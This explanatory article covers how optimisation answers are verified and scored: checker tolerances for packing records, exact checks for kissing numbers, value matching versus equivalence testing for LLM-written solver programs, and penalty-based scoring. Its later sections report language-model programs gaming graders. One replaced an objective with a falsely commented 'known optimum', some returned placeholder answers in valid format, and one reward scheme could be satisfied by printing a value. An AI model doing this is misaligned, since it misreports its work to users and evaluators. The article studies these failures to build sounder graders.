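Published records for this problem come from checkers with different tolerances. AlphaEvolve's checker allows none, while OpenEvolve's allows 10⁻⁶. ThetaEvolve uses OpenEvolve's tolerance during the search, and Wang and colleagues then shrink the radii slightly so that the results satisfy the constraints strictly. They give ShinkaEvolve's tolerance as 10⁻⁷, but *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) states that its main run used OpenEvolve's script with 10⁻⁶. ShinkaEvolve's record packing is valid under either tolerance, because shrinking each radius by 10⁻⁸ was enough to make it strictly feasible, which means no two circles overlapped by more than 2 × 10⁻⁸.

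| Result | Tolerance | Sum of radii |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | zero | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve, separate run with the strict checker | zero | 2.63597771 |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run after shrinking | zero | 2.63598284 |
| ThetaEvolve, record after shrinking | zero | 2.63598308 |
| ShinkaEvolve, main run as found | 10⁻⁶ | 2.63598310 |
| ThetaEvolve, highest score during search | 10⁻⁶ | 2.6359857 |

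ThetaEvolve's record exceeds AlphaEvolve's by 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, more than four times the most that a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ could add, so it would still lead without the shrinking. ThetaEvolve's record also exceeds that of ShinkaEvolve's shrunken packing by about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, but it falls about 2 × 10⁻⁸ short of the packing as found. A slightly smaller shrinkage might have changed the order.

The systems may well have found the same arrangement. Wang and colleagues remark that their packing looks close to ShinkaEvolve's. *GigaEvo* (Khrulkov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) and *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describe two more open-source systems that reached 2.63598. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild for New Discoveries* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists the records for EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents submit solutions to open mathematical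 problems and discuss them. The figure to beat there is 2.635983085, and no agent had beaten it by May 2026. If the systems did find the same packing, ranking them by the eighth decimal place would mostly measure how carefully each team refined it.

The tolerance also affects comparisons within one paper. Wang and colleagues tested whether training the model during the search improves the results. With the larger of their two models, the best score was 2.6359857 with training and 2.6359834 without. The tolerance alone can change a score by well over this difference of 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, and the record after shrinking is lower than both scores. The best scores on this task are therefore no evidence that training helps the larger model find better packings. With the smaller model, the best score was 2.5225 with training and 2.2491 without, a gap too large for a tolerance of this size to produce.

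Lange and colleagues conclude that a search can allow some tolerance and restore strict feasibility at the end. Their run with the strict checker needed more attempts than the main run and scored 5 × 10⁻⁶ lower, even after the main run's packing was shrunk to repair its constraint violations. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could be chance. The procedure is still sound, provided that the final score comes from the repaired packing.

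As records improve, even small tolerances become too coarse. On a related problem, packing 21 circles in a rectangle of perimeter 4, agents on EinsteinArena raised the record from 2.365832133 to 2.365832255. The argument with the slightly larger square also applies here, and it shows that a tolerance of τ can add about 12.9τ to the score. With τ = 10⁻⁶, that is roughly a hundred times the improvement. Confirming that such an improvement is real requires a tolerance below about 9 × 10⁻⁹, or none.

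EinsteinArena also requires a new leader to beat the old one by a minimum margin, which Bianchi and colleagues set separately for each problem. The margin should be small enough to reward gradual progress, but large enough that rounding differences between computers can't change the leader. These limits are far apart for the 26 circles. A tolerance of 10⁻¹² is thousands of times the rounding error in the calculation, yet it adds less than 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to the score.

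### A closed depot that ships ten crates

In a mixed-integer problem, some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers let these variables take fractional values for much of the calculation and accept a value as whole if it is close enough to a whole number. The allowed gap, called the integrality tolerance, is separate from the tolerance on constraints. In Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, the long-standing defaults are 10⁻⁵ for integrality and 10⁻⁶ for constraints.

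Suppose a company may open a second depot for 5,000 euros. The variable y is 1 if the depot opens and 0 if it stays closed, and x is the number of crates it ships. Modellers commonly link the two with the constraint

x ≤ My,

where M is a number larger than any plausible shipment. If y is 0, x must be 0 as well, and if y is 1, the constraint has no practical effect.

Now let M be 10⁶ and let the solver return y = 10⁻⁵. The product My is 10, so the constraint permits x = 10. The integrality tolerance counts y as zero, so the depot counts as closed although ten crates pass through it, and the objective includes only 5 cents of the 5,000-euro opening cost. This is not a bug, because every value is within the tolerances. The integrality tolerance causes the error because M multiplies it. If y were exactly zero, the tolerance on the constraint itself would allow only a millionth of a crate through.

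The modeller can reduce the leak by choosing M as small as the problem allows. If the depot can't handle more than 100 crates, M = 100 is enough, and y = 10⁻⁵ then permits only a thousandth of a crate. Keeping the original M and tightening the integrality tolerance to 10⁻⁹ has the same effect, but the solver may take longer or run into numerical trouble.

A grader cannot rely on a model-written program to do either. It can require y to be exactly 0 or 1 in the output and then recheck all constraints with that value. The plan above fails this check because 10 is greater than 0. But the check would also reject a program with a sensible plan whose only fault was passing on the solver's y. To avoid this, the grader can ignore y, treat the depot as open whenever it ships anything, and charge the full 5,000 euros. The plan is then feasible, and its score includes its real cost.

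### Repairing an answer before scoring it

Shrinking the circles is a form of repair. Berthold and colleagues needed a repair method because some of their improvements on published packings were about as small as the solvers' tolerance. They note that nonlinear solvers tend to improve the objective by violating constraints within the tolerance.

The method has three steps. The first lowers the solver's tolerance from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. The second tightens the constraints in the model, so that a solution which violates the tightened version by up to 10⁻⁸ still satisfies the original. The third adjusts the solver's answer in high-precision arithmetic to recover the remaining margin, until every constraint holds with zero tolerance in double precision. Tightening the constraints worsens the objective by roughly the shadow price times the margin, and the third step recovers some of that loss. The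 main drawback is the programmer time it takes, since the right adjustment depends on the problem.

Berthold and colleagues point out that their final check is not a proof, because double precision can round a tiny violation down to zero. For circles in a square, a verifier can avoid this rounding by calculating with exact fractions. Every double-precision number is a whole number multiplied by a power of two, so it can be written exactly as a fraction, and Python's standard library supports fraction arithmetic. If the verifier compares squared distances, the constraints need only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A computer can check all 325 pairs of circles and 104 edge conditions in well under a second. If a packing fails by 10⁻¹⁶, shrinking the radii by a similar amount can repair it, and the loss is too small to show on a leaderboard.

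A solution that slightly violates a constraint can't always be repaired. The best arrangement in *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) has 841 spheres touching a central one in 12 dimensions. The paper also describes 842 points with a largest inner product of 0.500901, where the limit is 0.5, and 844 points with 0.504404. The closest pair among the 842 is about 59.94° apart instead of the required 60°. A tolerance of 0.001 would accept the 842 points as a new record, and a tolerance of 0.005 would accept the 844. Nobody had managed to adjust the 842 points into a valid arrangement, and perhaps none exists nearby. The score here is a whole number of spheres, so a grader can't offset a small violation with a small deduction.

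### Exact checks for kissing numbers

A near miss can also lead to a real record, as happened on EinsteinArena in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve had raised the best known number of spheres from 592 to 593 in 2025. Agents on the site were trying to place 594 and were scored on how much the spheres overlapped. One agent replaced this score with a smoother formula that was easier to minimise, and the overlap fell from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰.

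A check in double precision can't distinguish an arrangement with an overlap of 10⁻⁵⁰ from a valid one. EinsteinArena's verifier calculates with 30 to 80 decimal digits, but extra digits alone don't prove an arrangement valid, because any overlap, however small, makes it invalid. The agent then noticed that most inner products were very close to whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. It rounded the arrangement to make them exact, and the verifier confirmed the result in whole-number arithmetic. Later work with the same technique reached 600 spheres, and a construction in a larger algebraic setting reached 604.

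Khrulkov and colleagues avoid rounding by requiring whole-number answers, following a formulation used for AlphaEvolve. A program must submit vectors of whole numbers that all have the same length, and the distance between any two must be at least that length. The verifier compares squared lengths and distances, so it never takes a square root. The 12 directions in three dimensions pass this test because each has a squared length of 2 and no two are closer than a squared distance of 2. The program never has to scale the vectors to length 1, so the rounding problem with √0.5 does not arise.

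Lin (2026), in *New Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 32–35 and 37–39*, shows that exact checks are affordable on a much larger scale. The seven arrangements contain between 352,320 and 768,916 points, and the points of one arrangement may have different lengths. For two vectors x and y, the 60° rule is ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ ½|x||y|, where ⟨x, y⟩ is the inner product and the lengths |x| and |y| may be irrational. Lin's program tests the equivalent condition

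⟨x, y⟩ ≤ 0 or 4⟨x, y⟩² ≤ |x|²|y|²,

which involves only whole numbers. It went through all of the roughly 900 billion pairs and found no violation. In every arrangement the closest pairs are exactly 60° apart, so with double precision and zero tolerance the verdict could have depended on rounding.

All the checks together took about five minutes on a laptop with 15 cores. The search had taken a day and a half on 760 server cores, roughly 20,000 times as much computing time. Preparing the data for exact checks took more work than running them. The arrangement in 38 dimensions has coordinates that involve square roots, so Lin had to rewrite it as whole-number vectors in 52 dimensions. Some entries are around 10¹⁷, too large to multiply in the usual 64-bit format, so the program used 128-bit numbers for those products. A verifier that multiplies them as 64-bit numbers can return a wrong result,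 because some common numerical libraries give no warning when whole numbers overflow.

### Intervals and certificates

Some arrangements can't be described conveniently in whole numbers. Interval arithmetic can handle these by replacing each uncertain number with a lower and an upper limit. After every operation, the computer rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the true value stays between them. A constraint provably holds if the whole interval lies on the permitted side.

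*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this method for one of nineteen new records found by an AI research system. In 25 dimensions, the system moved a layer of 552 points without changing the angles between them, which made room for one more sphere and raised the record from 197,579 to 197,580. Interval arithmetic confirmed the remaining strict inequalities. The other records rely on exact calculations with whole numbers and fractions.

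Interval arithmetic can confirm a strict inequality because there is a gap between the two sides, but it can't confirm that two spheres just touch. If all we know of √2 is that it lies between 1.414 and 1.415, then √2 × √2 lies between 1.999 and 2.003, and we can't tell whether it is at most 2. More digits narrow the interval, but 2 stays inside it. A verifier that counts "undecided" as a failure will reject every solution that touches a limit, unless an exact argument covers those contacts or the program leaves a small margin. Interval arithmetic also needs at least two calculations for each ordinary one, and the intervals can become too wide to be useful in long computations.

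A grader can check a given answer without an exact solver, but needs one to prove whether a better answer exists, or any answer at all. Exact solvers for mixed-integer linear problems do the decisive steps in exact fractions, and some also write a certificate that a short independent program can check. For example, if the constraints include x + y ≤ 1 and x + y ≥ 2, subtracting the first from the second gives 0 ≥ 1, which proves that the problem has no solution. For larger systems of linear constraints, the certificate lists the number to multiply each constraint by before adding them to get a similar contradiction. Exact solvers are usually slower than ordinary ones, and their certificates can be very large when some variables must be whole numbers.

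Even if the verifier uses exact arithmetic, the submitted answer may contain rounding errors. Suppose a program must divide a budget into ten shares that add up to exactly 1, and it returns 0.1 ten times. The stored value of 0.1 is slightly more than a tenth, so the exact sum is slightly more than 1 and the verifier rejects a correct answer. A program can allow for rounding in an inequality by staying slightly inside the limit, but an equation leaves no such margin. The grader can accept fractions written as "1/10", or read nine shares and calculate the last one itself. If neither suits the problem, it can allow an error of 10⁻¹² on that equation and keep the inequalities exact.

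## Checking the objective, and why a correct value can hide a wrong model

Once the verifier has accepted a candidate solution, the evaluator calculates its objective value. A solution is either feasible or not, and objective values can be compared only between feasible solutions, so the overloaded van's 14 km doesn't beat the 18 km of the best valid plan.

### Recomputing the value

Many programs return an objective value along with their solution. The evaluator should ignore this number and calculate the value from the solution and the original data, because the reported number may be made up or the result of a bug. For example, to save time, a routing program often updates its total distance using only the legs that changed instead of measuring the whole plan again. If one update omits the 3 km drive home from A, later totals will also leave it out, and the program will report 15 km for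 the 18 km plan.

The recomputed value shows which of two feasible solutions is better, but not how close either is to the optimum. If someone has solved the instance exactly, the grader can compare the value with the optimum. For large instances the optimum is often unknown, because no exact method finishes in time.

A proven bound is the next best value to compare a result against. In the delivery round, 12 crates need at least two trips. The trip that includes B is at least 10 km long and any other trip is at least 6 km, so no feasible plan is shorter than 16 km. This bound alone shows that the 18 km plan is at most 12.5% longer than the optimum. A bound can also reveal errors in the grader. If a grader that didn't check the load reported 14 km, the bound would prove that something was wrong.

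If the reference is only the best known value, a program that beats it may have found a better solution or a bug, and a program that matches it may still be far from the optimum.

### One missing constraint, two instances

Many programs leave the search to a solver, such as Gurobi or CP-SAT, the constraint solver in Google's OR-Tools library. The program describes the problem to the solver as variables, constraints and an objective. Researchers call this description a model or a formulation, and "formulation" avoids confusion with language models. When a solver reports "optimal", it has found the best solution to the formulation, but the formulation may differ from the problem the user described.

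Benchmarks often grade such programs by value matching: they run the program and compare its optimal value with a stored answer. Suppose the task is to maximise 3x + 2y subject to

x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 10, x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0.

The best solution is x = 4 and y = 0, with a value of 12. A program that leaves out x ≤ 10 also returns 12 and passes. In a second instance, the limit on x is 2 instead of 10. The correct value is 10, from x = 2 and y = 2, but the faulty program still returns 12.

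Even a perfect verifier would accept the faulty program's answer on the first instance, because x = 4 and y = 0 is feasible and optimal. It would reject the answer on the second, because 4 is more than 2. Checking the returned solution therefore protects anyone who uses it, but anyone who wants to reuse the program on new data also needs test instances in which each constraint affects the answer.

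Value matching can also reject correct work. *SOVER* (Bhattacharyya and Baranwal, 2026) gives the example of a company that must buy at least 100 units from two suppliers. One charges $4 a unit and can deliver 60, while the other charges $6 and can deliver 70. The cheapest purchase costs $480. A program that counts in cents finds the same purchase but reports 48,000, so value matching fails it. An evaluator that recomputes the cost from the purchase gets $480 either way.

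Sometimes the stored answer is wrong. In *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, Li and Hai (2026) point out that an earlier team had to correct the answers in two widely used benchmarks, NL4OPT and IndustryOR, before using them.

### How often a matching value hides an error

Estimates of how often a correct optimal value hides a wrong model vary widely. In *OptArgus*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had experts label 6,292 formulations and programs written by language models. Among those with the right optimal value, up to 31.1% contained a structural error, depending on which language model wrote them. Typical errors were turning "exactly two" into "at most two", or allowing fractions where the problem needs whole numbers.

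A smaller audit found far fewer such errors. *Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) covers problems whose solutions must stay feasible when the data vary within set limits. Three experts examined 64 outputs from an ordinary language model and 64 from AutoREM, which adds a memory. Of the ordinary model's 58 outputs with matching values, 3 were structurally wrong, compared with none of AutoREM's 62. Value matching therefore understated AutoREM's advantage, which was 6.3 percentage points by matching values and 10.9 by the experts' judgement.

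Zhu and Xu (2026), in *ModelEquivBench*, found no case in which the values matched but a proof showed that the formulations differed. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 346 tasks each and compared the resulting formulations with reference formulations in exact arithmetic. They proved that 49, 35 and 25 of the programs that ran successfully differed from the reference. In 42, 31 and 22 of these cases the optimal value was wrong, which value matching can detect. The absence of proven differences among programs with matching values is only weak evidence that value matching is safe, because the method often could not determine whether two formulations allowed the same solutions. It proved that they did not in only 13 cases across the three models.

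These rates also depend on what counts as an error. If a program omits the whole-number requirement and the solver happens to return whole numbers, an expert marks the formulation as wrong even though the answer is right. That verdict is correct if the program will run on other data, but harsh if only this one answer is needed.

Running and returning a solution is much weaker evidence of a correct model than a matching objective value. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites tests on problems with several interacting parts. Solvers found feasible solutions for 91.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's formulations, but only 0.5% of the formulations were correct. The solvers had checked each solution only against the constraints in the program.

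### Training on matching values

Value matching is popular in training because it needs only one stored number per problem. In *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write out its reasoning and then a program that calls a solver. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the model earns 1 if the program runs and its value matches the stored answer, and 0 otherwise. The value matches if its absolute or relative error is below 0.0001.

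The prompt requires the program to print its own optimal value. A program could therefore earn the reward by printing a value that the language model worked out in its reasoning, unless the surrounding code confirms where the number came from. The reward also includes no check of the constraints. Even so, people who examined the outputs found fewer errors of meaning after training, so the reward improved the formulations overall.

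Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, use no stored answers. A single language model alternates between inventing problems and solving them from their descriptions. Its solution includes a declared formulation and a program, which each earn part of the reward. A separate solver rebuilds the declared formulation and computes its value, so printing a number is not enough to earn the formulation's part of the reward.

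Their tolerance is 1%, wide enough to hide a missing requirement. Guan and colleagues describe a golf course that must carry 80 guests with as few carts as possible. A golf cart carries four guests, a pull cart carries one, and at most 60% of the carts may be golf carts. The correct answer is 29 carts. A formulation that allows fractions of a cart gives 28.57, which is 1.5% too low, so it fails. With 800 guests, the correct answer is 287 and the fractional formulation gives 285.71, which is only 0.4% too low, so it passes.

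Self-play adds another risk, because the correct value comes from the formulation the model wrote when it invented the problem. If the problem description leaves out one of the formulation's constraints, a solver that follows the description exactly may get a different value and lose reward.

### Testing whether two formulations are equivalent

A stricter grader compares the submitted formulation with a trusted one. Suppose both use the same variables, and one minimises f while the other minimises g. They have the same optimal solutions if two conditions hold:

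- a point is feasible in one formulation exactly when it is feasible in the other;
- for any two feasible points x and y, f(x) ≤ f(y) exactly when g(x) ≤ g(y).

If x* is optimal in the first formulation, then f(x*) ≤ f(y) for every feasible y. The second condition then gives g(x*) ≤ g(y), so x* is also optimal in the second formulation. Switching from dollars to cents satisfies both conditions, because it never changes which of two purchases is cheaper.

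Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's tool, SOVER, looks for a counterexample to each condition. A language model first matches the variables in the two formulations. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, then searches for a counterexample. For example, a workshop might earn $50 per desk and $30 per bookshelf, make up to 100 pieces in total and sell at most 70 bookshelves. A formulation that omits the bookshelf limit has the same best plan, 100 desks, as one that includes it. The SMT solver can still tell them apart because only the formulation without the limit allows 80 bookshelves.

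The missing constraint x ≤ 10 is harder to detect. Since x + y ≤ 4 already keeps x at or below 4, the two formulations have the same feasible solutions with these numbers. The difference appears only if the checker replaces 10 with a symbol u that can take any value. SOVER can treat data this way, and u = 2 with x = 4 is then a counterexample.

SOVER classified 2,173 of 2,178 pairs of linear formulations correctly, and an earlier method, EquivaMap, classified 1,935 correctly. EquivaMap has a language model propose how the variables correspond, then tests the mapping on the optimal solution of one instance. Of 243 pairs in which one formulation lacked a constraint that did not affect the optimum, SOVER recognised 241 as different and EquivaMap 197. A language model asked directly whether the two formulations were equivalent got all 243 right, but it also called about 70% of the equivalent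 pairs different and recognised only 1 of 243 equivalent pairs related by a linear change of variables.

SOVER fixes the number of variables before it starts, so a proof for five cities does not cover six. In *FLARE*, Robbins, Lawless and colleagues (2026) aim for proofs that cover every instance. Their definition requires a rule for converting each feasible solution of one formulation into a feasible solution of the other, and a second rule for converting back, both of which must preserve the order of objective values. A language model translates the formulations into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and then tries to prove that such rules exist.

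The difference matters for constraints added to speed up a solver. A language-model system called EvoCut proposed one for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The constraint ruled out triangles through the first city. This is harmless with four or more cities, because a triangle can't visit them all, but with three cities the only possible round trip is a triangle, so the constraint removes every solution. It had passed EvoCut's own checks, which tested it on particular instances. Robbins and colleagues found five invalid constraints of this kind from EvoCut, and four invalid reformulations from another project.

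They tested four methods on 54 pairs of formulations, 12 of which were not equivalent:

| Method | Invalid pairs accepted (of 12) | Valid pairs rejected (of 42) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value matching on one instance | 7 | 2 | 2 s |
| EquivaMap | 5 | 5 | 6 s |
| FLARE, with a Lean proof | 0 | 0 | 411 s |
| FLARE-NL, a language model's verdict without a proof | 0 | 0 | 14 s |

The pairs are deliberately difficult, so value matching would probably accept a smaller share of ordinary mistakes. FLARE's perfect result was with Claude Opus 5, and it depends on the language model used. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the result fell to 79.6% because the model failed to find some proofs. A failed search does not show that a formulation is wrong. A proof is also reliable only if the translation into Lean is correct, although a specialist who reviewed all 109 translations in the test collection found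 no errors.

Both approaches need a trusted formulation. Li and Hai designed tests that work without one by changing the data and solving again. A larger budget must never make the best plan worse, and if all requirements fall to zero, a cost-minimising plan should cost nothing. If a task requires deliveries and the capacity they depend on drops to zero, the formulation should have no solution. If it still has one, the capacity constraint is missing or wrong.

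These tests flagged none of 326 correct formulations. They caught 56.1% of the main kinds of error that Li and Hai inserted, and 40.4% of the errors that left the optimal value unchanged. They have to miss some errors, because a correct formulation may also give the same answer after the data change. An older method, ReLoop, reports a possible missing constraint whenever an extreme change in a number moves the optimal value by less than 5%. Li and Hai's version of ReLoop flagged 54.9% of the same correct formulations. Such a test can still be useful despite false alarms. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, ReLoop raised the share of correct formulations from 22.6% to 31.1% for Claude Opus.

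### Provided and verified answers in CP-SynC-XL

A benchmark with a verifier for each problem can check the returned solution instead of matching values. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with CP-SynC-XL, a benchmark of 100 problems and 4,577 instances. Any feasible solution is correct for 58 of the problems, and the other 42 require an optimal one. The results cover only 2,565 instances because the researchers excluded those that their reference solver could not settle within 256 seconds.

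Three language models from around the end of 2025 each wrote a reusable program for every problem in three ways. The first was plain Python, where the language model had to write the search itself. The second was Python with OR-Tools, where the program passed a formulation to the CP-SAT solver. The third also used CP-SAT, but the language model wrote the formulation in MiniZinc, a language designed for stating constraints.

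An answer counted as provided if it arrived within 256 seconds in the right format, and as verified if it also passed the reference check. Fidelity is the share of provided answers that passed. With a prompt that asked only for a correct program, the results were:

| Program written in | Language model | Provided | Verified | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.8% | 29.1% | 60.9% |
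| Plain Python | GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.1% | 63.4% | 81.2% |
| Plain Python | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.8% | 60.6% | 85.6% |
| Python with OR-Tools | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.3% | 43.9% | 83.9% |
| Python with OR-Tools | GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.6% | 70.2% | 89.3% |
| Python with OR-Tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| MiniZinc | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.8% | 30.0% | 88.8% |
| MiniZinc | GPT-5.3-Codex | 56.5% | 52.2% | 92.4% |
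| MiniZinc | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.8% | 54.4% | 92.5% |

DeepSeek's plain Python programs had the lowest fidelity in the study, 51.9%, under a second prompt that also asked for speed. Almost half of the answers these programs returned were wrong.

A grader that checked only the format would have rated GPT-5.3-Codex's plain Python and OR-Tools programs equally, although the OR-Tools programs solved 7% more of the instances. MiniZinc programs returned the fewest answers, but a larger share of those answers were right. Plain Python doesn't check the answer a program returns, whereas CP-SAT returns only solutions that satisfy the formulation, and MiniZinc also rejects some faulty formulations before the search starts.

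The study sorts the results into five classes. An answer can be correct, or feasible but suboptimal. It can also contradict the reference constraints, which the verifier establishes by fixing the answer's values in the reference formulation and finding that no solution remains. A small class called "invalid" holds the other rejected answers. The fifth class, "no solution", means that no well-formed answer arrived in time. It was the most common kind of failure, and most cases were timeouts. Suboptimal answers came mainly from plain Python, where GPT-5.3-Codex's programs returned 55 and Gemini's 28. With OR-Tools, GPT-5.3-Codex's programs returned 19 and Gemini's returned none.

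### Constraints lost in translation

With OR-Tools, most wrong answers contradicted the reference constraints: 188 of 214 for GPT-5.3-Codex and all 256 for Gemini. Wang and colleagues inspected the twelve problems with the most such answers, which accounted for 750 of the 837 cases across the three models. They attributed every case to a mistake in translating the description into a formulation. (DeepSeek's share of the total is uncertain, because the audit counts about twice as many wrong answers for it as the table above implies.)

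In 38% of the cases, the language model had dropped or weakened constraints from a long description. If a program includes only seven of nine constraints, CP-SAT solves the reduced problem and reports "optimal", with no sign that any are missing. In another 16%, the error came from a familiar template. In the travelling purchaser problem, a buyer may skip cities where there is nothing to buy, but two of the models forced the tour through every city, as in the travelling salesman problem.

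The other two causes raise doubts about the grader as well. In 36% of the cases, the program and the verifier disagreed about what the output meant. In a kidney exchange problem, all three models marked an unmatched pair by assigning it to itself, which the verifier rejected. In the last 10%, the program misread special values in the input, such as a fuel cost of zero, which GPT-5.3-Codex took to mean no road existed. The descriptions rarely explained these conventions. The verifier may therefore have wrongly rejected some of these answers, and the true fidelity may be higher than the table shows.

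Plain Python added another kind of wrong answer, in which the program returned something in the right format without solving the problem. For a problem about packing squares, GPT-5.3-Codex's program placed every square in the same corner on large instances. DeepSeek's program for a chessboard problem returned the board's squares in reading order after its search failed, with a comment that it would "hope for the best".

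### What asking for speed changed

The second prompt suggested standard techniques such as tighter bounds and extra constraints that exclude mirror-image solutions. Median speed-ups were only 1.03 to 1.12 times. In plain Python and with OR-Tools, 40% to 63% of the instances that programs solved under both prompts took longer under the second.

For GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini, the verified share changed by at most 3.6 percentage points in either direction. DeepSeek's OR-Tools programs fell from 43.9% to 36.5% verified, and their fidelity fell from 83.9% to 67.8%. Wang and colleagues call the pattern a "heuristic trap" and searched the programs for six changes that could explain it:

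| Change under the speed prompt | Written in | Share of programs | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds that the language model never proved | OR-Tools | 13.5% | DeepSeek's verified share fell by 6.7 points on average |
| Constraints rewritten in a form that slows CP-SAT | OR-Tools | 4.0% | One program timed out where the original needed at most 14 seconds |
| A ready-made answer passed to the solver | OR-Tools | 19.5% | Small average gains for all three models |
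| Incomplete search in place of a complete one | Plain Python | 16.2% | On one number puzzle, verified answers fell from 83% to 9% |
| An assumed optimum in place of the objective | MiniZinc | 0.7% | On a bus-driver problem, verified answers fell from 75% to 8% |
| Large amounts of redundant machinery | MiniZinc | 29.1% | On one path puzzle, verified answers fell from 100% to none |

The number puzzle shows how a faster search can miss answers. The original program tried every arrangement for small squares and used random swaps for larger ones. The new version dropped the exhaustive search and focused its swaps on rows and columns that broke the rules. It improved quickly at first, but could get stuck in arrangements that no single swap would fix.

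Some of the same techniques worked well when they were sound. For a knight's tour, in which a chess knight visits every square once and returns to its start, GPT-5.3-Codex's program found a tour with a classic rule of thumb and passed it to CP-SAT as fixed values. The verified share rose from 7% to 57%. Fixing the values was safe because any valid tour solves the problem, whereas in an optimisation problem, fixing a good but suboptimal answer would exclude the best one. A bound can also exclude the best answer. DeepSeek's bounds did harm on average, while those of the other two models came with small gains.

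### Refinement that never checks the answer

Each language model could revise its program in up to four rounds. The first check was whether the program ran on a small instance and returned well-formed output, and the second was whether it finished a harder instance within 30 seconds. Neither check compared the answer with the reference, so a program could pass both even if it was missing a constraint or returned a placeholder when its search ran out of time.

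Wang and colleagues compared the first working version of each program with the final one. Under the ordinary prompt, the verified share rose by 1.5 points in plain Python and by 3.5 with OR-Tools. Under the speed prompt, it fell by 0.2 points in plain Python and rose by 1.4 with OR-Tools. Almost all the gains came from instances on which the first version had crashed or returned malformed output. The median running time hardly changed.

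Revised programs often kept the faults that the request for speed had introduced, and revision could add new ones. When a MiniZinc program written under the speed prompt missed the 30-second limit, the feedback recommended still more bounds and redundant constraints. In the bus-driver problem, where the aim is to use as few shifts as possible, the last revision set the number of shifts equal to a lower bound in the input and deleted the objective. A comment in the code gave this number as the known optimum, but on most instances the real optimum was higher, so no valid schedule used so few shifts.

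The study limits these conclusions to programs that get only a few rounds of revision. An evolutionary search that ran a verifier on every version could discard a program with a false bound if at least one test instance exposed the error.

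## Combining feasibility and objective into one score

An evolutionary search must rank programs before it can choose parents, so its grader must combine the verifier's verdict and the objective value into a single number. Suppose the delivery round gains a customer D, who lives 15 km from the depot and wants 8 crates. D's order fills the van, so it needs a separate trip of 30 km, and the best valid plan grows from 18 km to 48 km. The table shows how four common rules score four plans. Scores are in kilometres, and lower is better.

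| Plan | Distance | Hard gate | Penalty of 20 per missing customer | Repair | Feasibility first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best valid plan | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| A separate trip for every customer | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Best valid plan without D's trip | 18 | ∞ | 38 | 48 | 55 |
| No trips at all | 0 | ∞ | 80 | 54 | 58 |

### The hard gate

A hard gate gives every infeasible solution the worst possible score:

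score = f(x) if x is feasible, and ∞ otherwise.

The gate gives failures a score of −∞ when higher scores are better. Zero is a safe score for failures only if higher scores are better and every feasible solution scores above zero. In the delivery round, where lower scores are better, a score of zero would put every failure in first place.

Georgiev and colleagues used a gate for Paul Erdős's problem of fitting n squares into a unit square so that the sum of their side lengths is as large as possible. A program scored −∞ if its squares overlapped or stuck out of the unit square. AlphaEvolve matched the best known packings for seven values of n between 10 and 50, but fell short of them for some larger values.

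Researchers in evolutionary computation call the gate a "death penalty". *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022) criticises it because the search gets no information from infeasible solutions, so it uses many evaluations and often fails. In the table, the plan that lacks one trip and the plan that lacks all of them both score ∞, so selection cannot favour the nearly correct one.

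This drawback is probably smaller when the evolved programs run their own search, as they often do in AlphaEvolve. Such a program can try thousands of infeasible arrangements and rank them by any measure, because the grader checks only its final answer for feasibility.

### How heavy a penalty must be

A penalty lowers the score in proportion to the violation. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, traces the idea to Courant in the 1940s. For a maximisation problem with constraints gᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ, let vᵢ be the amount by which x exceeds limit i, or zero if it stays within the limit. The score is then

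f(x) − w Σ vᵢ,

where w is the weight of the penalty. In convex problems, the shadow prices λᵢ determine how large w must be. The bound on what a tolerance can add to a score came from an inequality that holds for every x, feasible or not:

f(x) ≤ V(0) + Σ λᵢ(gᵢ(x) − bᵢ) ≤ V(0) + Σ λᵢvᵢ.

V(0) is the best feasible value. Subtracting the penalty from both ends gives

f(x) − w Σ vᵢ ≤ V(0) − Σ (w − λᵢ)vᵢ.

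If the penalty weight w exceeds the largest shadow price, every solution that breaks a constraint scores less than V(0), the best feasible score, so the best-scoring solution is feasible. If w is smaller than some constraint's shadow price λᵢ, a slight violation of that constraint improves the objective by about λᵢ per unit and adds a penalty of only w per unit, so an infeasible solution can score higher than V(0).

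The example of the trader's van of sand and bark shows how sharp this threshold is. The shadow prices are 20 euros per cubic metre and 20 euros per tonne. If the penalty is 15 euros per unit, each cubic metre of sand added to a full van earns 50 euros and exceeds the limits by 1 cubic metre and 1.5 tonnes, for a penalty of 37.50 euros. The score therefore rises by 12.50 euros with every extra cubic metre, however much is added. If the penalty is 21 euros per unit, the penalty for each extra cubic metre is 52.50 euros, and the legal load worth 320 euros has the best score again.

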